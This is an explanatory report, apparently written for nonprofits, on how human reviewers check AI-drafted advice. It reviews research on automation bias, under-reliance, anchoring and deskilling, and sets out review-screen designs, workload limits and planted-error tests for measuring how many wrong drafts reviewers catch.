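Caseworkers with the best chatbots still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, although almost every suggestion they saw was right. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always correct raised their accuracy from 22% to 65%, when following every suggestion would have raised it to 100%.

Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80% accurate, then lagged further behind as the chatbot improved. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". They conclude that, as chatbots improve, failing to use correct suggestions will be a much larger problem than following wrong ones. That is right as a count of errors, but the count weights every question equally. A nonprofit whose drafts are rarely wrong may still worry most about the error that causes someone to lose her home.

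Caseworkers who believed that their chatbot was accurate scored higher than those who doubted it, mostly because even the worst chatbot was more accurate (53%) than unaided caseworkers (49%). Following more suggestions therefore tended to raise a caseworker's score, regardless of what she knew about their quality. If the chatbot had been less accurate than its users, following more suggestions would have lowered their scores.

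Doctors also leave useful advice unused. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from AI, describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

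Under-reliance reduces accuracy and also wastes staff time. The invented charity's system produces 360 correct drafts a day. If supervisors wrongly rejected 5% of them, staff would spend three hours a day writing 18 replies from scratch, at 10 minutes each.

### A chatbot in daily use

In the experiment, every suggestion appeared on the screen whether or not the caseworker wanted it, but in daily work she has to decide to ask. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports on a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of them used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over the pilot and was highest at sites where staff had taken part actively in training and where managers and colleagues kept encouraging them. Sites that deal with many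 new people quickly also used it more than sites that work with the same people for months.

The same evaluation estimates that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%. This figure probably comes from the experiment, in which average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, a relative increase of 43%. It is not evidence that advice improved during the pilot.

Of the reasons caseworkers gave for using the chatbot less, only the fear of outdated rules was clearly about trust. According to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some checked people's benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred the official websites out of habit. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters or agencies. The fear of outdated rules was sensible, and caseworkers wanted each answer to show when its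 source was last updated.

Those who did use the chatbot liked that every answer listed its sources, and trusted it more than a general Google search. The sources help if caseworkers open them, but the pilot's published summary doesn't show how often they did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took the mere presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

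### Replacing a right answer with a wrong one

The caseworker experiment measured how much wrong suggestions changed people's answers, but it can't fully explain why. The explanations come mostly from studies of hospitals, paid online tasks and simulated flying. They probably apply to advice work too, though the effects may be much larger or smaller there.

The most careful way to measure automation bias is to record a person's own answer before showing them the system's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a particular genetic test.

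In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. These new errors made up about 7% of all the assisted estimates, in line with the 6–11% in earlier medical studies. The AI moved estimates closer to the truth on average, but at the one point where a decision depended on the number, following it caused slightly more errors than it fixed. The counts are small. No group repeated the task without AI, so some experts may simply have judged the image differently the second time.

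A figure like 7% can mislead a nonprofit because it is a share of all outputs, including the ones the system got right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists used a system that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 cases. They lost accuracy after seeing its prediction in 32 cases (0.6%), and in 12 of those (0.2% of all cases) they adopted a wrong prediction by the study's strict definition. These results are encouraging and show that experts with a good tool do not have to become careless. But the 12 adoptions are 10% of the system's 120 wrong predictions, and the 0.2% figure is so much lower mostly because the system was rarely wrong.

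Showing reviewers the system's reasons doesn't necessarily stop them from accepting its mistakes. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation for a wrong draft can be as persuasive as one for a correct draft, especially when the same model wrote the draft and the explanation.

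### Missing what the system does not flag

Automation bias also leads reviewers to miss problems that the system doesn't flag. Psychologists call these misses omission errors, and they matter most for tools that highlight problems in a letter or check an adviser's own work. An adviser who knows that the software marks deadlines may stop looking for them herself.

The standard evidence comes from aviation research. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on simulated flying, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them when something needed attention. The computer was very reliable, but when it failed to prompt them, they missed events that participants without it noticed by watching the instruments.

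The same thing could happen with the green tick in Penda's AI Consult. Clinicians using the tool made fewer errors overall, but that result reflects both the errors the tool prevented and any the tick encouraged. A nonprofit that buys a similar tool would need to look separately at cases where the software gave no warning but should have.

An ordinary drafted reply can cause omission errors too. If a tenant asks about her deposit and mentions an eviction notice in passing, the draft may answer only the question about the deposit. If every sentence in it is correct, a reviewer who checks the draft for mistakes will find none. She will notice that it ignores the eviction notice only if she also reads the tenant's message.

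### Starting from the draft

Reviewers who don't accept a draft outright may still end up close to it. This is anchoring: the first answer someone sees pulls her own judgement towards it. Researchers describe the pull with a weight, *w*:

final answer = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × system's estimate

If the weight *w* is 0, the adviser ignores the system, and if it is 1, she copies it. For example, if she would estimate a family's monthly income at £1,200 and the system's draft gives £1,600, a weight of 0.5 means she settles on £1,400.

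Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the pathologists' estimates. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55, so the two counted almost equally. Giving some weight to advice is reasonable, and people who get advice from another person usually move about 30% of the way towards it, which is often too little. However, the experts also moved towards the AI's bad estimates, although less than they did towards its good ones.

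Anchoring is more likely to affect judgments of degree, such as how urgent a case is, how much someone can afford to repay or how strong an appeal looks, than details that are either right or wrong, such as an eviction deadline. If the system rates a case as low urgency, a supervisor who would have called it urgent may call it moderately urgent. The records then show an override because she changed the rating, but the case still waits longer than it should.

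### The effort of rejecting a draft

Approving a draft usually takes one click, but if it is rejected, someone has to write a reply. In Caddy, a supervisor who rejects a draft has to write comments to replace it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 paid online participants in the United States. Each participant had to find a carbon dioxide emissions figure in each of ten tables from company reports. Every table came with a suggested figure that the researchers had set in advance. If they thought a suggestion was wrong, some participants only had to say so, while others also had to supply the correct value.

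Participants who had to correct wrong suggestions engaged less with the task and accepted more errors. This fits what is known about surveys, where people learn to give the answer that leads to fewer follow-up questions. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

The effect may be weaker for a supervisor at an advice charity, because she cares more about the outcome than someone paid to read emissions tables, or it may be stronger, because she has other cases waiting. The experiment still suggests that if a screen makes approving much less work than correcting, a nonprofit shouldn't expect good intentions or small rewards to make up for it.

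Participants' attitudes to AI, measured in a survey on automation a week before the task, predicted their performance better than age, education or any other demographic factor. Those sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much.

This seems to contradict the caseworker experiment, in which people who trusted the chatbot did better. The results probably differ because of what each group could check. The emissions figure was in the table on the screen, so sceptics could check it. The caseworkers could not look anything up, so those who doubted a suggestion had only their own incomplete knowledge to rely on. Scepticism helps a reviewer who has the guidance open and time to read it. Without those, a sceptical reviewer may replace the system's answer with a worse one.

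Attitudes also change with experience. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it outperforms people overall. Other research they cite found that users who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. A charity that starts a system on its easiest enquiries, so that staff get used to it, could therefore lead them to trust it just before they use it on harder ones.

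### Time pressure

The evidence that time pressure makes reviewers defer more is mixed. The pathologists did half of their estimates with a 10-second countdown on the screen. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates in each case. But when they wrongly followed the AI, they missed the true figure by about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Their reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant increase.

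With only 19 cases in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from a large number of cases, not a countdown. In some earlier experiments, people relied more on automation when they had little time, while in others they relied on it less.

Speed can also lower the catch rate for reasons other than deference, such as a supervisor having no time to open a tenant's earlier messages.

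### Rare errors and fading attention

Reviewers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, because people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner. The best-known demonstration is a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005. People searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

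If the same happened with drafts, reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors as the drafts improved. Suppose the invented charity's builder reduced the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 1%, and the catch rate fell from 70% to 40% because supervisors were used to finding nothing. About two wrong answers a day would then go out instead of 12, so service users would still be much better off. But the supervisors would spend a total of 20 hours a day reading 400 drafts to catch one or two mistakes.

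The caseworker experiment offers some evidence against this. In stretches of 15 questions, caseworkers agreed with the chatbot about as often when it made at most one wrong suggestion as when it made five to eight. The number of errors did not noticeably change how much they trusted it or how careful they were. But 45 questions take only about half an hour, and a supervisor who reads drafts every working day for six months has far more time to form a habit.

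Caseworkers' attention was already limited in that half hour. Midway through, the researchers included an attention check that told people to choose a particular wrong answer, and about 37% did not choose it. The researchers kept these caseworkers in the main results because they thought distracted staff were closer to normal working conditions. Excluding them made little difference to the results.

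One explanation for this deference is the way people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential review of aviation, medicine and military work, which gives this as the cause of both complacency and automation bias. Someone with several things to do will spend less effort on the one that seems to be going well. On a busy advice line, that is often checking the draft, because the draft looks fine and calls are waiting.

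Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar pattern, "approval fatigue", among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps and request permission along the way. After approving many requests, users stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on existing research rather than a new experiment, and much of their evidence comes from software developers. A form-filling agent that asks a caseworker to confirm thirty fields creates much the same situation.

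### Loss of skill after long use

A reviewer needs to know the subject to judge a draft, and she may lose that knowledge if the system does most of the work. Bainbridge, the psychologist who called monitoring an impossible task, also argued in 1983 that operators get less practice as a machine does more, which leaves them less prepared when it fails.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that even experienced staff can get worse at a task within months if a system usually helps them with it. The study covered four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors performing colonoscopies spot growths that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without the tool, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before its arrival to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so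 other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

There is no similar measurement for benefits or housing advice. Rules in these areas also change, so staff who stop looking them up could fall behind quickly. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a task with AI may not develop the reasoning needed to step in when it fails.

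Advice charities depend on trainees becoming supervisors. A trainee who gets approved answers from Caddy might learn just as much from a well-written draft and its links as from asking her supervisor, or she might learn only how to pass answers on. We can't tell which from the pilot's figures on confidence, because a trainee can feel more confident in her advice without being better able to work it out alone.

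### Leaving responsibility to someone else

When two people check a draft, each may assume that the other will catch any mistakes. For example, the adviser may think the supervisor has verified the rule, while the supervisor thinks the adviser has told the system everything relevant.

The psychologists who ran the flying experiment later tested whether a second person helps by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events the computer failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training some participants about automation bias reduced the number who followed wrong instructions, but not the number who missed unannounced events.

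The crews worked side by side and saw the same screens, so they were not independent checks. A supervisor and an adviser have different information, and a second reviewer can also give an opinion without seeing the draft. The experiment gives reason to doubt that adding a second approver to the same screen makes a service safer, but it doesn't show that two separate judgements would also fail to help.

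Reviewers can also come to see the system or its builder as responsible for the answer. A volunteer who knows that the charity tested the software and that a large company made the model may feel that someone better qualified has already judged the answer. This explanation is plausible but mostly inferred, because the experiments described above measured what people did with the system's output and do not separate this belief from ordinary trust in a tool that is usually right.

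### Reviewers who overrode faulty scores

Some reviewers do catch a system's mistakes. The best example comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016 a statistical tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each referral. After the launch, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so for a time staff saw some scores that were too high or too low.

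In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared those scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were using it. But although nobody had told them which scores were faulty, they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

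These workers had information and experience that the Los Angeles caseworkers lacked. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, so a score that didn't match the history would stand out. The county had screened calls without a score until 2016, and experienced staff knew how to judge a referral without one. The caseworkers in the experiment had only a short description of an imaginary person, a suggestion and their memory of the rules.

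The Polish job-centre advisers had real people in front of them but rarely had the time or information to question their system's categories, so their position was closer to the caseworkers' than to the Allegheny staff's. The authority to override a result was not enough in Poland, while the Allegheny staff overrode results even though they needed permission. Access to other evidence about the case seems to have mattered more, though comparing two such different services can't prove it.

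The Allegheny study is observational, because the faulty scores arose by accident. It also concerns a single number that staff could compare with a family's file, whereas a drafted letter contains many statements, and a reviewer would have to check each against a source. In the invented tenant's case, the supervisor could make a similar comparison if the message showing when the notice arrived were open beside the draft.

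## Designing the reviewer's task

A reviewer may let a wrong draft through because she saw it before forming her own view, because checking it was too much work, or because rejecting it would have taken longer than approving it. Each cause requires a different change to her task. Most changes make reviews slower, so a nonprofit should keep the slowest ones for cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

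### Answering before seeing the draft

The builder can hide the system's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own, so that she doesn't start from the system's. Designers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt quick judgements.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two early tests with AI advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its advice did better and followed it less. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. People who made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards were the most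 accurate.

Agudo and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the benefit of judging before seeing the AI's rating may not last. They asked 150 people to rate defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low from witness statements, and in one case the AI contradicted the statements. Of those who judged this case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But once the first group saw the wrong rating and could revise their answer, only 43% were right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong rating outright. Another 67 overrode the AI but settled on "medium", which was also wrong.

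A trial with doctors found no gain in accuracy from answering before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it. The trial was too small to detect that difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better. Those who answered first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who didn't follow the procedure.

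The AI in this trial scored 87% alone, so doctors usually gained by following it. That makes the trial weaker evidence about a reviewer whose main job is to catch the occasional wrong draft. Even for that job, making people decide first doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing steps reduced bias from the AI's recommendations.

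The reviewer's answer can also influence the model. In a comparison of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had entered them first, but in only 3% when the AI worked alone. The AI had been instructed to disregard the diagnoses the doctor entered. The builder should therefore generate the draft before the reviewer answers and keep her answer out of the model's input.

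Writing a full reply before seeing the AI's draft would use up the time the draft was meant to save. In an eviction case, the reviewer could instead record only the deadline. If this added a minute to every review at the hypothetical charity, the average wait at 200 cases a day would rise from 1.3 minutes to nearly 10. Limiting the step to the 28 urgent cases would add only 28 minutes of staff time a day.

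### Explanations and the cost of checking

Builders often add an explanation to the system's answer to help reviewers spot mistakes, but the explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A reviewer may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and checking it may take her as much work as answering the question herself.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations with an AI that combined several kinds of data. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations improved the overall result but did not help people tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, highlights a large experiment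 in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

Explanations help when they make checking the AI's work easier than redoing it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. The main task was solving a maze. In a hard maze, a line drawn along the AI's route lets someone check whether it crosses a wall much faster than she could solve the maze herself. Similarly, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify.

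For the eviction case, a poor explanation would be "The deadline has passed because tenants have 14 days to respond." To check it, the reviewer has to find the rule, the starting date and the tenant's messages. A better explanation would be "Notice arrived 3 March (tenant's second message). Rule: 14 days from arrival. Deadline: 17 March." The reviewer can compare each part with its source in a few seconds.

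### Putting the source passage beside each claim

Reviewers often find it too much trouble to follow a link to the guidance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier studies opened external sources only 10–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Each claim came with two evidence documents in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim.

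Among participants who got no written explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55–57% of those who got one. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from the evidence. A reviewer's screen could show the source passages immediately and keep any longer explanation closed until she asks for it.

Participants still accepted about 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts. Everyone could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many more they would have accepted without it. Reading also took time, with sessions averaging 30 minutes for eight claims and a questionnaire.

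The quotation itself has to be genuine. In Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, the model gives the document and paragraph numbers it used, and ordinary software copies the quotations from the original. This prevents invented quotations, though the model can still choose the wrong paragraph or leave out an exception in the next one. Nava adds links so caseworkers can read each passage in context, but a builder could save them the click by also showing the neighbouring paragraphs.

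The service user's messages should come before the draft on the screen. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people viewed products with an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in different orders. Whichever people saw first anchored their opinion. The reviews could still change an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary had much less effect on people who had already read the reviews. Shopping is very different from benefits advice, but putting the messages first has no downside.

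### Asking for a reason

If a reviewer has to give a reason only when she rejects a draft, approving is easier. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that difference and makes her pause before approving.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether having to give reasons changes which AI suggestions people accept. Each of 129 university students received eight AI suggestions for improving a short proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Half of the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Writing reasons cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions didn't fall (81% without reasons, 86% with them), so the students who wrote reasons were more selective, rather than just more likely to reject any suggestion.

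Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about 2 minutes to 5. That adds roughly 22 seconds per decision, or almost two and a half hours a day if the invented charity asked for reasons on all 400 drafts.

Many of the reasons were thin, such as "it's reasonable" for a flawed suggestion. Some students gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. A supervisor who has to justify hundreds of approvals a week would probably start reusing a phrase too.

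A more specific question might work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't make the task feel more demanding. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, though it was less effective. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither, or even worse.

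For an advice charity, the equivalent question is "Which fact about this person does the answer depend on?" In the eviction case, that fact is the date the notice arrived, and a reviewer who has to name it is more likely to look for it.

### Making rejection as easy as approval

Asking for reasons on both sides only partly equalises the work of approving and rejecting, because someone still has to write a new reply after a rejection. The builder can send rejected drafts to an adviser who has time set aside for rewriting, so the reviewer can move on. The charity still has to pay for that time, which comes to more than three hours a day if reviewers reject 5% of its 400 drafts.

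A rejection should also count as a finished review. If managers count only the replies a supervisor sends, each rejection makes her look slower. The screen shouldn't offer an "approve all" button, because it makes accepting ten drafts less work than questioning one.

### Several suggestions instead of one

A single confident suggestion can look like the correct answer, especially to someone new. Empower Work's designers worried that newer counsellors would send such a reply without considering whether it suited the conversation. The assistant therefore offers several replies, but few enough to read during a live conversation.

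According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Empower Work's early prototypes had an open text field where counsellors could ask the AI anything, alongside buttons for suggested replies, resources and a summary. The field slowed counsellors down and gave them more to think about. A counsellor could also have sent a question meant for the AI to the help seeker by mistake. The organisation removed the field and kept the buttons.

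Speed also affected the choice of model. At launch, larger models wrote slightly better suggestions but took up to a minute, which was too long in a live conversation. Six months later, newer models were much better at emotionally complex replies without the same delay. Counsellors compared examples side by side and preferred the newer model even though it was a little slower, so Empower Work switched.

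Since Empower Work moved the AI assistant to the middle of its training course, counsellors have learned the core counselling skills first and then practised using the assistant with supervisors. Experienced users also rewrote sample AI replies as they would send them, and Empower Work turned these into guidance with before-and-after examples. In one example, a worker was choosing between staying in a bad job for another five years to keep medical cover in retirement and moving to an employer that might be no better. The assistant suggested a useful question, which the counsellor rewrote in her own voice and at a slower pace.

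Counsellors could choose whether to use the assistant, and a volunteer council of counsellors tested changes to it. After six months about 65% of counsellors used it at least once a shift, and a year later nearly all active counsellors did. Counsellors went from handling about two conversations at once to nearly three, and spent 60% less time on summaries and 41% less on sharing resources. Empower Work measured all of this itself, and several things changed at once, so nobody can tell how much the choice of replies contributed.

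Showing the reviewer several suggestions works well when a conversation has more than one good next step. An eviction deadline has only one right answer, so three versions of it would just give the reviewer more to read, and all three could be calculated from the wrong date.

### Who should review

The people who benefit most from a system's suggestions are often the worst at noticing when they are wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. In another experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell as follows:

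| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged them to trust the rest.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When shown a wrong AI label without an explanation, the online participants answered incorrectly 76% of the time and the tutors 66%. The tutors' experience helped, but not nearly enough to make them reliable reviewers.

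A charity should therefore match reviewers to cases by subject as well as seniority. A supervisor who has spent ten years on debt may know less about a housing deadline than a volunteer who used to be a housing solicitor. The builder can store the subjects each person is qualified to check and send each draft only to people qualified in its subject. New volunteers can check directions to a food bank or a list of documents to bring, while supervisors check benefit refusals and legal deadlines. Any reviewer should be able to click once to hand off a case she can't judge, without it counting against her.

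### A second reader for severe cases

One reviewer will miss some errors however well the screen works. If each of two reviewers catches 70% of wrong drafts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. In practice, reviewers often miss the same errors. Suppose the first reviewer misses three wrong drafts in ten, two of them because the case file lacks a crucial fact. A second reviewer with the same file can catch at most one more.

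When two people review a draft, they should work from different information where possible. In an eviction case, the adviser who spoke to the tenant could record when the notice arrived and what deadline follows, while a housing supervisor works out the deadline from the file. Neither should see the other's answer or know whether the other has approved the draft. If their deadlines differ, someone phones the tenant to check.

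Breast cancer screening offers a precedent for using two readers selectively. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used software to score each mammogram's risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk images, and one read the others. This reduced the reading workload by 44% compared with having two radiologists read every image, and it found at least as many cancers. A charity can likewise assign two reviewers to its highest-risk advice drafts and one to the rest, although drafts are very different from mammograms and the radiologists also had the software's help. At the invented charity, a second review of the 28 urgent cases, at three minutes each, would take 84 minutes a day.

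### Limits on workload, and regular practice

Even a good screen won't help a reviewer who is too rushed or tired to use it. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on the AI when a countdown was running, but their experiment didn't establish a safe number of cases per hour. A charity can work out a provisional limit from its own timings. At 3.8 minutes per case, including corrections, a supervisor could finish nearly 16 an hour without a pause. Leaving a fifth of her time free would bring that down to 12 or 13.

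Each stretch of reviewing also needs a time limit. European aviation rules normally allow airport staff to screen X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Reading drafts is more varied, so 20 minutes may be stricter than necessary. If the invented charity's three supervisors followed this pattern over their five-hour shifts, they would have 10 hours in total for reading, enough for at most 200 drafts. They could make corrections between stretches of reading. This schedule would leave no spare time for a rush, so the charity would need a fourth supervisor or fewer cases to review.

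When reviewers reach the limit, the system should stop giving them cases and alert a manager, who can call in help or tell people to expect a delay. The system shouldn't send the remaining drafts unchecked.

Reviewers also need to keep practising the work they are checking. In a few cases a week, the builder can hide the draft until the reviewer has written her own answer, then show it to her for comparison. This keeps her looking up the rules and helps her learn where the system tends to go wrong. Similarly, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. At the invented charity, each unaided answer takes 6.2 minutes longer, so ten a week would add about an hour to each supervisor's work. Ten is only a starting point, and a supervisor who covers several subjects may need more.

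### One screen for a benefits answer

In this invented case, a woman asks whether she can claim a housing payment. The rules exclude anyone with savings over £16,000, but don't count backdated benefits received in the past year. She has £18,000 in the bank and mentioned in an earlier message that £3,000 of it was a backdated benefit paid last month. Only £15,000 counts, so she qualifies, but the system's draft says she doesn't.

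The reviewer first sees the woman's full messages and can consult the relevant guidance, but she sees no draft. The screen shows the question "Does she qualify?" with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". The reviewer chooses "yes", and the system stores her answer without giving it to the model.

The reviewer then sees the draft, split into separate claims. "You have £18,000 in savings" appears beside the message in which the woman gave that figure. "The limit is £16,000" appears beside the exact passage from the guidance, with the date of its last update and the paragraphs before and after it. The passage supports the draft, so a reviewer who checked only that passage might approve it and miss the exception for backdated benefits in the next paragraph. The screen also shows a notice that the reviewer's own answer differs from the draft.

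Before choosing what to do, the reviewer answers one question in writing: "Which fact about her does this answer depend on?" She writes "£3,000 is backdated benefit". She must answer the question whichever button she presses, and all the buttons are the same size.

| Button | What happens next | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Send | The woman receives the draft | Approved unchanged |
| Edit and send | She receives the corrected reply | Both versions, and which claims changed |
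| Reject | An adviser with time set aside writes a new reply | Which claim was wrong; a completed review |
| Ask her | The system sends the reviewer's question, and the case returns to the same reviewer when she replies | Which fact was missing |
| Pass on | A benefits specialist reviews the case without seeing the first reviewer's answer | Unable to judge; neither approved nor rejected |

Whichever button the reviewer presses, the system also stores their first answer, their reason and the time they took. Nava's chatbot has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a comment box, so caseworkers can report problems such as an outdated policy. The buttons here also decide what the woman receives, so the records have to distinguish between wrong drafts, missing facts and reviewers who didn't know the subject.

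If the first question and the written line add 40 seconds to each review, using this screen for 40 refusals and deadlines a day would add about 27 minutes. Replies about opening hours don't need it. Reviewers write only one answer because Ghosh and colleagues found that adding a second question could undo the benefit of the first. However, they also answer a quick "yes" or "no" beforehand, so the charity should try the screen with and without that step before making both compulsory.

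## Testing whether the check works, and when to loosen it

To find out whether a new screen or a lighter workload helps, a charity has to measure how many wrong drafts its reviewers stop. Most systems already record the override rate, the share of reviewed drafts that reviewers change or reject. But two reviewers with the same override rate can catch very different numbers of mistakes.

### Override rate and catch rate

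When the invented charity reviews the riskier half of its drafts, the queue holds 200 drafts, 32 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong drafts and needlessly rejects 2% of the good ones changes about 26 drafts, an override rate of 13%. Someone who changed 26 drafts at random would have the same override rate but catch about 4 wrong drafts instead of 22.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the reviewer goes from changing 26 drafts a day to changing 15. The builder may have halved the number of wrong drafts, so that only about 5 a day now get past the reviewer. Or there may be as many wrong drafts as before, but the reviewer now catches only 35% of them and misses about 21 a day.

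*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, suggests comparing how often reviewers override the system with its measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing. Even if the two rates match, the reviewer may be changing the wrong drafts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends also reading individual cases.

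### Planting known errors

A charity can measure the catch rate by putting drafts with known mistakes into the review queue. Airports have long done this with baggage X-rays. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to a small share of the bags, and staff know that it does. When someone presses the alarm button, the software tells them at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, they check the bag again without the added picture. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 staff at a European airport over four years. Results on the fakes predicted how well staff found real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

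At an advice charity, experienced advisers would start by taking closed cases, removing anything that identifies the service user, and putting one realistic mistake into a correct draft. It is best to base the mistakes on ones the system has made, such as counting a deadline from the wrong date or quoting last year's benefit rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers with similar errors in drafts about company finances, including figures from the wrong period or the wrong company.

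Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. People also tend to miss omissions.

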